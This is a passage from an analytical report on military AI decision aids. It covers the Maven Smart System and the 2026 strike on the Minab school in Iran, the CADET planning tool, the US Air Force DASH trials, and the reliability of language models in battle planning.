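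Mimran, by contrast, argues that a system with plenty of good targets would remove the temptation to rely on weaker intelligence. He told AFCEA that human teams do this when they run out of good targets, and that he had seen it lead to violations of the law. The accounts of Lavender cast doubt on his argument, because they describe officers lowering the threshold when the list ran short. A larger supply would not help if commanders responded by demanding still more targets.

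As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany consider a stricter rule on civilian harm for strikes that used decision-support software. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow it only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that defining a high-value target would be hard, and that the rule might encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians. The rule would also require a record of which strikes the software had contributed to, and an army that regards its system as simply a database might not accept that the rule applied.

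## Maven Smart System and the strike on the Minab school

Palantir develops the Maven Smart System, which brings US military intelligence together on one display and helps commanders choose what to attack. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American forces were using Maven to plan their strikes when Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

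The Israeli officers who used Lavender said the program sometimes picked out the wrong people. The mistake about Minab began instead in a US database that still listed the school as part of an Iranian naval base. Some staff had reportedly expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence. Palantir says identifying such problems is not its responsibility.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account of it is a Bloomberg report from September 2026, in which unnamed officials described the findings. Several newspapers, including the Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express, summarised that report. The officials admitted serious failures on their own side, which makes their account more believable, but they also had a reason to share the blame with a contractor.

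### From a drone feed or a database to a proposed target

Maven takes in drone video, satellite pictures, radar tracks, maps and written intelligence. It draws on more than 150 sources, according to Focus' *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Ukrainian account of the Bloomberg report. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, describes two main parts. The first is a set of computer vision programs, which contractors trained on large amounts of drone footage and other imagery to pick out objects such as vehicles. The second is the Maven Smart System itself, which combines the feeds and shows the results in one place.

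A vision program can mark a truck in drone footage, and an officer who sees the mark can propose the truck as a target. For buildings, planners preparing a campaign usually draw on intelligence agencies' records, which list each building's location and purpose. The site in Minab reportedly entered Maven from such records.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the military relied on Maven in the Iran campaign to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly, according to The New York Times (2026). Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then review each proposal, so Maven is a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon.

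A 2019 raid in Syria illustrates the limits of computer vision. US special forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that his friends had been driving him home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was right, Maven still detected the vehicle correctly, but it could not identify the people inside.

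### Figures for speed and figures for accuracy

Pentagon officials mostly describe Maven's performance in terms of volume and time. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, on the number of targets struck in the war's first 38 days. Terrill, in Military Times, gives the count for the first 96 hours and the amount of text the system processes. Zee News, repeating a Bloomberg report, cites people familiar with the Pentagon's review on the time saved in preparing targets. The only accuracy figure is an older one in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

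| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Targets struck in the first 24 hours | More than 1,000 |
| Targets struck in the first 96 hours | More than 2,000 |
| Targets struck in 38 days | 13,000 |
| Text processed each day | About 6 million pages |
| Preparing proposed target lists | Much of the work cut from hours to minutes |
| Objects identified correctly | Roughly 60 per cent |
| Proposed targets that were really military | Apparently unpublished |
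| Outdated records that the software flags | Apparently unpublished |

The 13,000 targets work out at about 340 a day. That rate depended on the supply of missiles and aircraft as well as on software, and Stanley claimed only that Maven helped. The total includes mistaken strikes as well as correct ones. If planners had misidentified 1 per cent of the targets, American forces would have attacked 130 wrong places and the total would have been the same.

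The 60 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the objects were, what the weather was like and how often human analysts identified the same objects correctly. A program that recognises six in ten tanks under trees might be doing well. The figure also has little bearing on Minab, where the people planning the strike needed to know who was using the building and did not need software to find it.

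The reported reduction from hours to minutes applies only to preparing proposed target lists, which included checking that each target suited the operation's objectives. A target could pass that check even if it no longer existed. In principle, staff could have used the hours saved to review new imagery, but the officials' account suggests that the size of the opening attack took up that time.

### Adoption from Somalia to the whole Marine Corps

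The Pentagon began using Maven's algorithms in its campaigns in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google, the first technology partner, left the project in 2018 after protests over its involvement in targeting, and Palantir replaced it. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract extended the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands in 2024. The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion the following year.

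The number of Maven users grew fastest after the war with Iran began. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026, and more than 100,000 did by September. In March, the month the Minab investigation started, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Commands that depend on one system for that many jobs have fewer independent tools for noticing its mistakes.

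The Marine Corps had given Maven only to specific commands, over a single classified network. An agreement of 1 October 2026 opened it to every command, including the reserves, on any network they may use. Before a training summit in August, the Corps said that about 5,500 Marines had used the system in the previous month. It has also replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, so Maven now handles routine paperwork as well as targeting.

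Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* reports that NATO and Ukrainian forces also use Maven. Poland has since signed a five-year agreement, worth about $300 million, under which every branch of its armed forces will receive the system, named Saturn. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports the Polish defence minister's statement that preparations had included three years of testing, discussions and exercises. If Poland published the results of those tests, they would give other buyers better evidence of the system's reliability than further contracts would.

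James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, explained the demand by saying that "once they see the power of it, they want to sign up". He was describing people who adopt software after a demonstration. They may also have heard good reports from colleagues who used it in the war, which are better evidence, at least of whether the system is convenient and fast. But colleagues who helped strike a thousand targets will seldom have learned which were mistakes.

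Shabibi examined Maven's early use in Somalia to try to find out whether it affected harm to civilians. He found no evidence that it had reduced harm, but Airwars, which published the analysis in November 2026, said in the headline that harm had increased. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven's algorithms, so he could not compare strikes made with and without the software. A change in the number or type of operations could also have raised the toll. The analysis still weakens any general claim that the software protects civilians, because such a claim should be supported by figures.

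### A school listed as a naval base

The school stood less than 100 yards from a base belonging to the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. It had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's study of satellite imagery, which Livingstone cites, found that the school was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

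In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Analysts looked at the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. These details come from an earlier Bloomberg report, which the Los Angeles Times published as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

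The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter information by hand. In 2020 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, wrote that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Under the military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for target lists and no-strike lists. A school missing from the no-strike list therefore lacks one protection, and if the same database lists it as a naval base, it also becomes a possible target.

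Such records take a long time to update. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old target records, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had not made Iran's navy a priority. By February 2026, targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery of Minab.

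### The last checks before the attack

Shortly before the war, negotiations between the United States and Iran collapsed, and the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault. Planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. The record of the Minab site went into Maven, which helped combine it with other information and rank it among the other targets.

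The proposal then passed several groups of human reviewers, and officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the site's military status stayed high throughout. Extra reviewers add much less protection when they all rely on the same evidence. If five people each independently catch half of all wrong records, only one wrong record in 32 gets past them all. But if all five start from the same database entry and the same old pictures, they are likely to miss the same mistakes. An imagery specialist who expects a naval compound may also mistake a playground for a parade ground.

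US doctrine includes a further, optional step called target vetting, in which officials check the intelligence behind a target, including any new imagery and any disagreement over what the target is. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, vetted targets before the war, and if the school was among them, the vetting also failed.

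The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff did not review the site. They map where civilians are, judge whether any are near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that before doing so, he polled his top commanders in 2025, and all of them wanted to keep the programme intact.

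A full team might have saved the school, because its members would have been looking for civilians rather than a naval base. But ten people would have had only days to check about 100 targets each. It would have been best to start with sites near homes and schools, and Minab would have ranked high among those if the team had a map showing the school.

Two Tomahawks struck the school and its surroundings. Estimates of the total killed vary more than estimates of the number of children. Airwars (2026), in a record updated on 8 October, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Livingstone, relying on UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead. Klare gives more than 170, and Bloomberg's June report gives nearly 200, an estimated 120 of them children. NDTV's *"Will Find You"* (2026) gives 156 dead, including 123 children. It also quotes an Iranian embassy as saying that all 168 victims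 were children. That contradicts Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which cites Iranian state media for a figure of 123 children among 168 dead.

### The warning that staff expected from Maven

The officials said some people at Centcom relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It added that nothing had shown that its product caused the mistake.

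Both accounts could be true. The company may have built exactly what the Pentagon ordered, and the software may have run without a fault, while its users relied on a check that it never included. Displaying satellite pictures and database records together is a different task from comparing them. Users might understandably expect a program that combines the two to flag disagreements between them, especially if they have seen it do impressive things with the same data. The 2019 remark was also in a third place, which had no link to the database.

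To see the effect of such a misunderstanding, suppose that 10 of 1,000 records are out of date. Software that flags eight of them leaves two wrong records unflagged, while all ten go unflagged if the software never looks for old records. An officer who opens an unflagged record sees the same screen in both cases, but the record is about five times as likely to be wrong in the second.

If the officials are right, this was automation bias, as when a ship's crew takes a blank display to mean there is no danger. More experience with Maven would not necessarily have corrected it, because users could see and report the crashes in DCGS-A but would see no sign that a warning was missing. Somebody had to tell the staff what Maven did not check, or test them with planted outdated records to find out what they believed it checked.

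The reported expectation also calls for some caution. The officials spoke of some personnel, and it is unclear whether they were analysts who could have looked at new imagery or commanders who received a finished list. An officer interviewed after a disaster might also remember relying on the computer more than he did, because otherwise he would have to admit that he did not look. Maven's training materials would show what the Pentagon told users about outdated records, and its logs might show who opened the Minab record and for how long.

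Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) reports, citing CNN, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story. If the report is accurate and the warnings covered Minab, then people overrode an automated alert. That would greatly weaken the case for better warning software, since commanders in a hurry could dismiss its alerts too. It would not clear the staff who relied on Maven, because the warnings may have appeared in the database but never reached Maven's users.

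### The case for blaming people and old records

Livingstone cites Semafor's reporting that humans, not AI, were responsible for the mistake. A former CIA director told a conference in November that he believed the attack was a human judgement made with help from AI. Nothing suggests he took part in the investigation.

No public evidence shows that Maven generated the target or altered its description. The database entry for the site was wrong years before anyone put the site into Maven, and a planner working from a printed list would have had the same false entry. People failed to connect the analyst's tool to the database, chose the size and date of the assault, and cut the staff who look for civilians.

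A human makes the final decision with every decision aid, so the human decision at Minab does not mean that Maven had no effect. Staff who trusted Maven to catch outdated intelligence may have checked less carefully themselves. Commanders also might not have tried to strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day without software that could prepare the lists in time. With a shorter list, planners might have left out a minor naval site or had time to check it again.

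The second of these points is uncertain. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and if it had insisted on the same number of targets without Maven, the staff would have had even less time for each target. Whether the software made the mistake more likely depends on what commanders would have done without it. The investigators interviewed the people who could answer that, but their report may not address it, because investigators don't usually ask what would have happened otherwise.

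The old record seems to have been the source of the error, and misplaced reliance on Maven seems to have been one of several reasons it went uncorrected. The officials described a series of preventable lapses rather than a single decisive one. It is still unclear how much that reliance contributed. Amnesty International USA complained in June that the public had no further information about AI's possible part in the decision, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive had admitted he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

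Blaming the data also does little to help a buyer of the software, because all large intelligence databases contain old records, and the Pentagon knew this one did. An aid that works well only with accurate records will therefore make mistakes in use, and its users need to know how many. Palantir can fairly say it did not cause the bad data, but the Pentagon still needed to find out what happened when ordinary staff used Maven with data of that quality, at the speed Maven made possible.

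### Checking tools added after the strike

Palantir has since built new tools for Maven. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. In June the Pentagon introduced its own AI project for a similar purpose. A simple version of such a tool would compare each target with public sites such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That check might well have flagged the Minab school, which had a play area visible on Google Earth.

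The same person said that the tools had already found some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many outdated records the tools missed or how many of the anomalies were false alarms. If the tools flag 300 of 1,000 targets and only five of the flagged records are wrong, tired reviewers may start to dismiss the flags without reading them.

The new tools also change what staff can infer when Maven shows no warning. Before the strike, staff who expected a warning were apparently relying on a function that Maven lacked. Maven now has that function, so they have some reason to trust it, but they cannot know how far to trust it until somebody measures how often it fails. If the tools mostly search public maps, for example, they will do little to protect a clinic that no map shows. Commanders might also treat the tools as a reason not to rebuild the civilian-harm teams, although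 by August the Pentagon was considering partly restoring them.

### The UN findings and the American response

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the Minab strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It cited a US failure to take feasible precautions to verify that the target was military. The mission reached the same conclusion about a second American strike that day, in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. Its report is not binding, but prosecutors could use it as evidence.

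By the mission's reasoning, the military had to take feasible precautions regardless of what Maven could do or which program or person it had expected to do the checking. The visible walls, entrances and play area make it hard to argue that nobody could have identified the site as a school. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes.

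The Trump administration at first tried to attribute the strike to Iranian forces. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. In May the head of Centcom, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces. President Trump said in June that it might never be possible to determine fault and that he did not think the United States was to blame. Yet an official told the Associated Press, for a reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

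The investigators submitted their work to Centcom in April. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. More than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth in October with questions about civilian casualties. By then his advisers had told some Pentagon staff that they meant to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report.

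Iran said in November that it had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries over the strike, and that it was considering going to the International Criminal Court. A court that accepted one of these cases might be able to demand Maven's records, though the US government would probably resist on grounds of secrecy. Congress may get information sooner, because the House defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report of its investigation into the strike within 30 days of completing it. Officials say the investigation has been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon still describes it as ongoing, and the 30 days would not begin until that changes.

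## Software that drafts battle plans: CADET, the US Air Force trials and language models

A tester could mark the database's record of the building in Minab as wrong because the building was a school. A battle plan has no such reference answer, since several plans may suit the same mission and how well any of them works depends on an enemy who is trying to make it fail.

Suppose a brigade must cross a river by one of two bridges, and the enemy has enough troops to defend only one. An attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time at the undefended bridge and 30 per cent at the defended one. If the brigade's planning software always picks the northern bridge, an enemy who has noticed will defend it, and the attack will succeed only 30 per cent of the time. A staff that chooses by tossing a coin will succeed 55 per cent of the time, whichever bridge the enemy defends. But when the toss selects the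 northern bridge, the staff's plan may look exactly like the software's, so a judge who reads a single plan cannot tell whether its author is predictable.

The outcome of a battle doesn't reliably show whether the plan was good either. A plan with a 70 per cent chance of success fails three times in ten, and a worse plan often wins. To reliably tell a planner whose plans succeed 70 per cent of the time from one whose plans succeed 60 per cent of the time, a tester would need about 350 battles with each. Only a simulation could supply that many, and its results would depend on its designers' assumptions about the enemy. The transport planners who used DART had an easier task, because they could check most of a schedule by arithmetic.

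### How CADET turned a sketch into a plan

The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, or CADET, wrote detailed battle plans for US Army brigades and divisions. The Army and DARPA funded its development from the mid-1990s. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), Kott, Budd and colleagues describe how they built it and how they tested it in the early 2000s.

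An Army commander starts with a sketch map and a short statement, which might order one task force to attack along a named route and finish destroying an enemy battalion. Three or four staff officers then spend two to eight hours working out what each unit must do and when. They record the result in a synchronisation matrix, a large table with time periods across the top and functions such as artillery, supply and intelligence down the side. CADET did the staff's work and left the basic idea to the commander.

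An officer entered the sketch as 2 to 20 main tasks, along with the units and the usable routes. The program picked the most important or most tightly constrained task and applied a rule that broke it into smaller ones. For laying a minefield, the rule checked whether the unit was within range of the spot and had enough mines, and added a move or a resupply if needed. The program then gave each new task a unit, a time and a route, estimated losses and the use of fuel and ammunition, and went on to the next batch. It produced a plan of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

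CADET also tried to anticipate the enemy. If one brigade was due to pass through another's lines, a rule searched for enemy artillery within range and predicted that it would open fire. A second rule then assigned units to find the guns and fire back. CADET planned no further than that, because the developers found later moves too uncertain to be worth planning. The program did not compare the enemy's options to find the most damaging one. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that it might predict a reaction that an intelligent enemy would avoid, in which case a large part of the plan would be wrong.

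When CADET could not meet every constraint, it finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem, so that the officer could change the plan or accept the risk. Officers could also watch the program build the plan a few tasks at a time, but once they felt confident in it, they typically had it write the whole plan at once. They had some difficulty understanding the finished matrix, although its format was familiar. The developers suggest that a matrix works well as shorthand for a person's own thinking but less well as an account of someone else's. An officer who struggles to follow 500 actions may therefore not notice a mistaken one.

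### Nine officers grade plans without knowing who made them

For their experiment, the developers took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises and obtained the matrices that the exercise staffs had written by hand. They ran CADET on sketches of the same attacks without adapting its rules. A retired officer then edited its plans, changing or deleting no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the entries.

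The developers disguised the plans so that the judges' attitudes to computers would not affect their grades. They made two versions of each plan. Human plans appeared in their original style and in CADET's uniform style, while CADET plans appeared unchanged and with added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms. Nine Army and Marine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded four plans each, and none received two plans for the same attack. They gave one mark from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility and another for completeness, where 5 meant typical quality at the time. They also described how each plan compared with those they usually saw.

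The human plans averaged 4.4 and CADET's averaged 4.2. The grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. Some judges strongly disliked the length of CADET's matrices, apparently because they thought staff officers had wasted time on the detail, which suggests that they took the disguised matrices for human work.

CADET took about 0.4 person-hours per plan, including some 20 minutes for the retired officer's review. The developers estimated that human planners took about 16 person-hours. Nobody had recorded the actual time, so the estimate came from people who had seen similar exercises. The developers also left the time needed to enter the sketch out of CADET's total, because they expected a future headquarters to receive it in digital form. Even if human planners took only half the estimated time, CADET was 20 times as fast.

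Kott and colleagues conclude that the program saved this time "without loss of quality". The experiment was too small to establish that. Nine judges each graded four plans, which gives 36 grades, or about 18 for each side. If the grades were independent, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. CADET's plans could therefore have been up to 1.5 points worse than the human ones, or up to 1.1 points better.

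The plans' appearance may have mattered more than who wrote them. In their original styles, CADET's plans scored 4.4 and the human ones 3.9. Since the human plans averaged 4.4 overall, the copies in CADET's style must have scored about 5, although the developers had not changed their essential content. This difference could also be chance, but it is a reason to be cautious about experts' grades for neat documents.

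Even so, this comparison was much better evidence than a demonstration, because the judges did not know who had made each plan and graded human plans by the same standard. These experienced officers read lightly edited CADET plans and found them roughly as good as a staff's.

But nobody fought the battles that the plans were written for. CADET's rules came from military experts, and judges with the same training may have rewarded familiar ideas that a real enemy would have expected. Some planners had warned the developers that a computer's plans would be predictable. The grading could not test this, since each judge saw at most one of the plans for each attack. An opposing team that had studied 50 of CADET's plans would have been a better test.

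An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, also compared officers planning by hand with officers using CADET as part of a larger set of tools. The officers with the software finished much faster and produced plans of comparable quality, and the experimenters saw no sign of planning by rote. Kott and colleagues give no scores for that comparison.

### Deep Green's possible futures

DARPA sought proposals in 2008 for Deep Green, which was far more ambitious. One component, Blitzkrieg, was supposed to simulate the ways a battle might develop from the current situation. A second, Crystal Ball, would estimate how likely each one was and revise the estimates as reports arrived. The commander would sketch plans on a screen and see the decisions that lay ahead.

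DARPA has since ended the project and does not seem to have published figures on how often the forecasts came true. Forecasts are easier to score than plans. If a program gives a 70 per cent chance to each of 200 events, such as an enemy unit reaching a crossing by noon, about 140 should happen. One wrong forecast proves little, but the results of all 200 would show whether the commander could trust the percentages.

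### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is the most prominent recent series of trials of planning software. In the first trial, in April 2025, operators, companies and Air Force programmers spent two weeks in Las Vegas building prototype tools, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The second and third trials, later that year, produced most of the figures that officers now quote.

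In DASH 2, six company teams and one military team built software to match weapons to targets. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), an official release from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), says the developers watched crews work unaided and then designed tools for them. DASH 3 also had seven teams, which worked with American, Canadian and British operators on a broader task. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, says the software proposed whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route together with the refuelling aircraft and jamming it would need.

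| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Match a weapon to a target | Draft a course of action |
| **Software's time** | About 8 seconds for 10 options | Under 1 minute |
| **People's time** | 16 minutes for 3 options | About 19 minutes |
| **Quality of the software's options** | "On par" with people; 70% valid for one tool | 97% viable for the best tool |
| **Quality of people's options** | No percentage given | 48% viable |

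The times and numbers of options for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude, who spoke to reporters in September 2025. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that he also told them the machine-made options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In his example, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a day when cloud would block its view. He thought two weeks had been too short to build in the necessary checks, and expected a person would have to review the options for the foreseeable future.

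The release about DASH 2 says the software was about as accurate as people. This is consistent with the general's remarks, since the human crews may also have made unworkable plans. The release adds that changing one algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The developers may be right, but this improvement is predicted rather than measured, and a change that fixes the known failures on about 20 problems may help less with the next 20.

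Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software in DASH 2 was about 400 times as fast as people. General Claude's figures give a ratio of 120 if one compares the software's 8 seconds with the crew's 16 minutes, and 400 if one also accounts for the software producing ten options and the crew three. Neither ratio measures how much time a crew would save, because the crew must also check the software's options.

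Officers could spend most of their time checking the software's solutions. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to review the solutions to one problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. In practice the officer would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, so the share of invalid solutions among those few matters much more than the total number.

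### What "viable" meant in DASH 3

The comparison of 97 per cent with 48 per cent is the strongest published claim for the quality of AI planning. But Henley does not say who decided whether a plan was viable, what criteria they used or whether they knew which plans came from software. If the criteria were mostly fuel, timing and distance, software that calculates all three would do well, and people short of time would make mistakes. That would be a real advantage for the software, but it would not show whether the plans would have succeeded against an enemy.

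The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent is for people in general. Picking the best of several tools after the test exaggerates its quality. If seven tools each produced viable plans 85 per cent of the time, and the judges scored 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 95 per cent. Such luck could hardly explain the whole gap between 97 and 48, but it could make a good tool look nearly perfect. A fair comparison would use the results of all seven tools or test the winner again.

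The DASH 3 simulation did not include weather, which had featured in General Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH 2. The organisers added some weather effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, said his team wanted to add weather data to future tools. He also said it had seen no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. How much this shows about the true rate depends on how many outputs the team checked. If it checked 100 and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Ohlund later told Breaking Defense (2026) that the comparison between people and machines came with many caveats.

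The published DASH 3 percentages describe the software alone and people alone, although the Air Force intends them to work together. Better scoring of the plans would not fill this gap. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said she was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools. She called some of their outputs "about 80% solutions", which needed more work but gave her a good start. Her account is useful evidence that the software was convenient. To find out whether her trust was justified, the judges would have had to score the plans that she and the other operators finally chose.

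The Air Force continued the trials in 2026. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, describes a larger event in Las Vegas, called MASH, that combined tools from earlier DASH trials. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysts were still working on the data but early trends showed much faster decisions. For another DASH trial in July, the Air Force asked companies for tools that would recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force officer led the crew.

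Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that researchers measured the operators' workload in the July trial, but gives no percentage of viable plans. The Air Force has built shared software that lets several companies' tools run in the same test. This could make a fair comparison easy, because every tool could receive the same problems. The organisers want tools that do well to move on to the classified networks where operators would use them, so it is more urgent than it was in 2025 to publish, or at least record, the failure rates.

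### What a language model adds

A developer who finds a bad task in a CADET plan can look up the rule that produced it, which is impossible with a language model. The model can also place a brigade on a nonexistent road, in wording as confident as the rest of the plan. Ohlund singled out language models as at risk of hallucinating because their developers may not have trained them on military jargon and acronyms.

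Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which advanced models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Asked about things that do not exist, some models invented an answer up to 94 per cent of the time. HalluLens does not measure errors in battle plans, and a planning tool would normally supply the model with maps and unit records instead of relying on its memory. Kane and Chaudhry do not name the models, and newer ones may well have surpassed them. Still, the range shows that a buyer who knows only that a product uses an advanced language model knows very little about how often it will be wrong.

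Developers can catch some of these errors with ordinary software that checks whether every road in the plan is on the map, whether any unit is in two places at once and whether each aircraft has enough fuel. Such software cannot check a prediction that the enemy will probably retreat. A fluent paragraph defending that prediction might persuade a tired officer more than CADET's crowded matrix would have.

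A language model's answer can also change with the wording of the request. If one officer asks for a plan to "seize the bridge by dawn" and another asks for a plan to "take the crossing before first light", they might receive different plans. The difference is harmless if both plans would work, but not if one leaves out the reserve or fails to account for a civilian evacuation route. Testers who write every request in the same careful style would miss errors that depend on wording. They could measure the problem by having ten officers phrase each order in their own words and counting how often a serious error appeared in some versions but not others.

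CADET's rules stayed the same until somebody edited them, but companies replace their language models every few months, and each new version can make different mistakes. Suppose the old version makes serious errors in 20 of 400 test plans and the new version in only 12. The new version is better on average, but if ten of its 12 errors are in plans that the old version got right, officers who had learned to watch for the old mistakes will be watching for the wrong ones. The tester would have to rerun all 400 cases to find this out.

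US policy gives testers little time. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the armed forces to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, and a presidential memorandum in June reinforced the deadline. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum called for reliable systems but named no office to check them. The Pentagon's operational test office, which had evaluated DCGS-A, lost about half its staff in May 2025 and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Pentagon therefore relies largely on tests that the companies supply.

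A reasonable argument for the deadline is that new models are usually more capable, so a long delay could leave officers using a tool that makes more mistakes than its replacement. Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this argument and want faster security approvals, but they insist on keeping an independent check of what a model can do, however quickly it is approved. That seems right, because a higher average score on a company's benchmark does not show that a new model plans better with military data.

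### Whether planning tools need a different standard

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability should not be the only standard for software that drafts plans. He accepts that standard for software that identifies vehicles, because someone can in principle check each identification and retrain the program if it is wrong. But a plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to its logic. Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, such as what an enemy intends, which have no objectively correct solution.

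Pfaff would judge whether the whole team of people and machines fits its situation. He asks whether the team presents the relevant facts clearly, produces plausible explanations that help people act, and corrects itself when events prove it wrong. Commanders would assess this repeatedly during an operation. He compares such a team to a predator, which can survive without catching everything it chases.

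He also warns that a more reliable machine can be more dangerous. He draws on work by John Zerilli and others to argue that people stop paying attention to software that is nearly always right, and lose the skills they would need to take over. CADET's users, who soon stopped watching it build a plan, may be a mild example. But worse software would not necessarily make an army safer, since people must notice its extra errors before they can correct them. His argument is a good reason to measure the errors that remain after people review the output.

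Pfaff is right that a plan has no reference answer, but he seems to concede too much. Most plans depend on many questions that do have right answers, such as whether an infrared sensor can see through cloud or whether a unit has enough fuel to reach its objective. A tester can count such errors without knowing whether the plan as a whole is the best one. Counting has already proved useful for identifications. Kane and Chaudhry report that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly in Army evaluations in which human analysts managed 84 per cent, a gap that no one could have found by asking whether the analysts thought Maven was a good fit.

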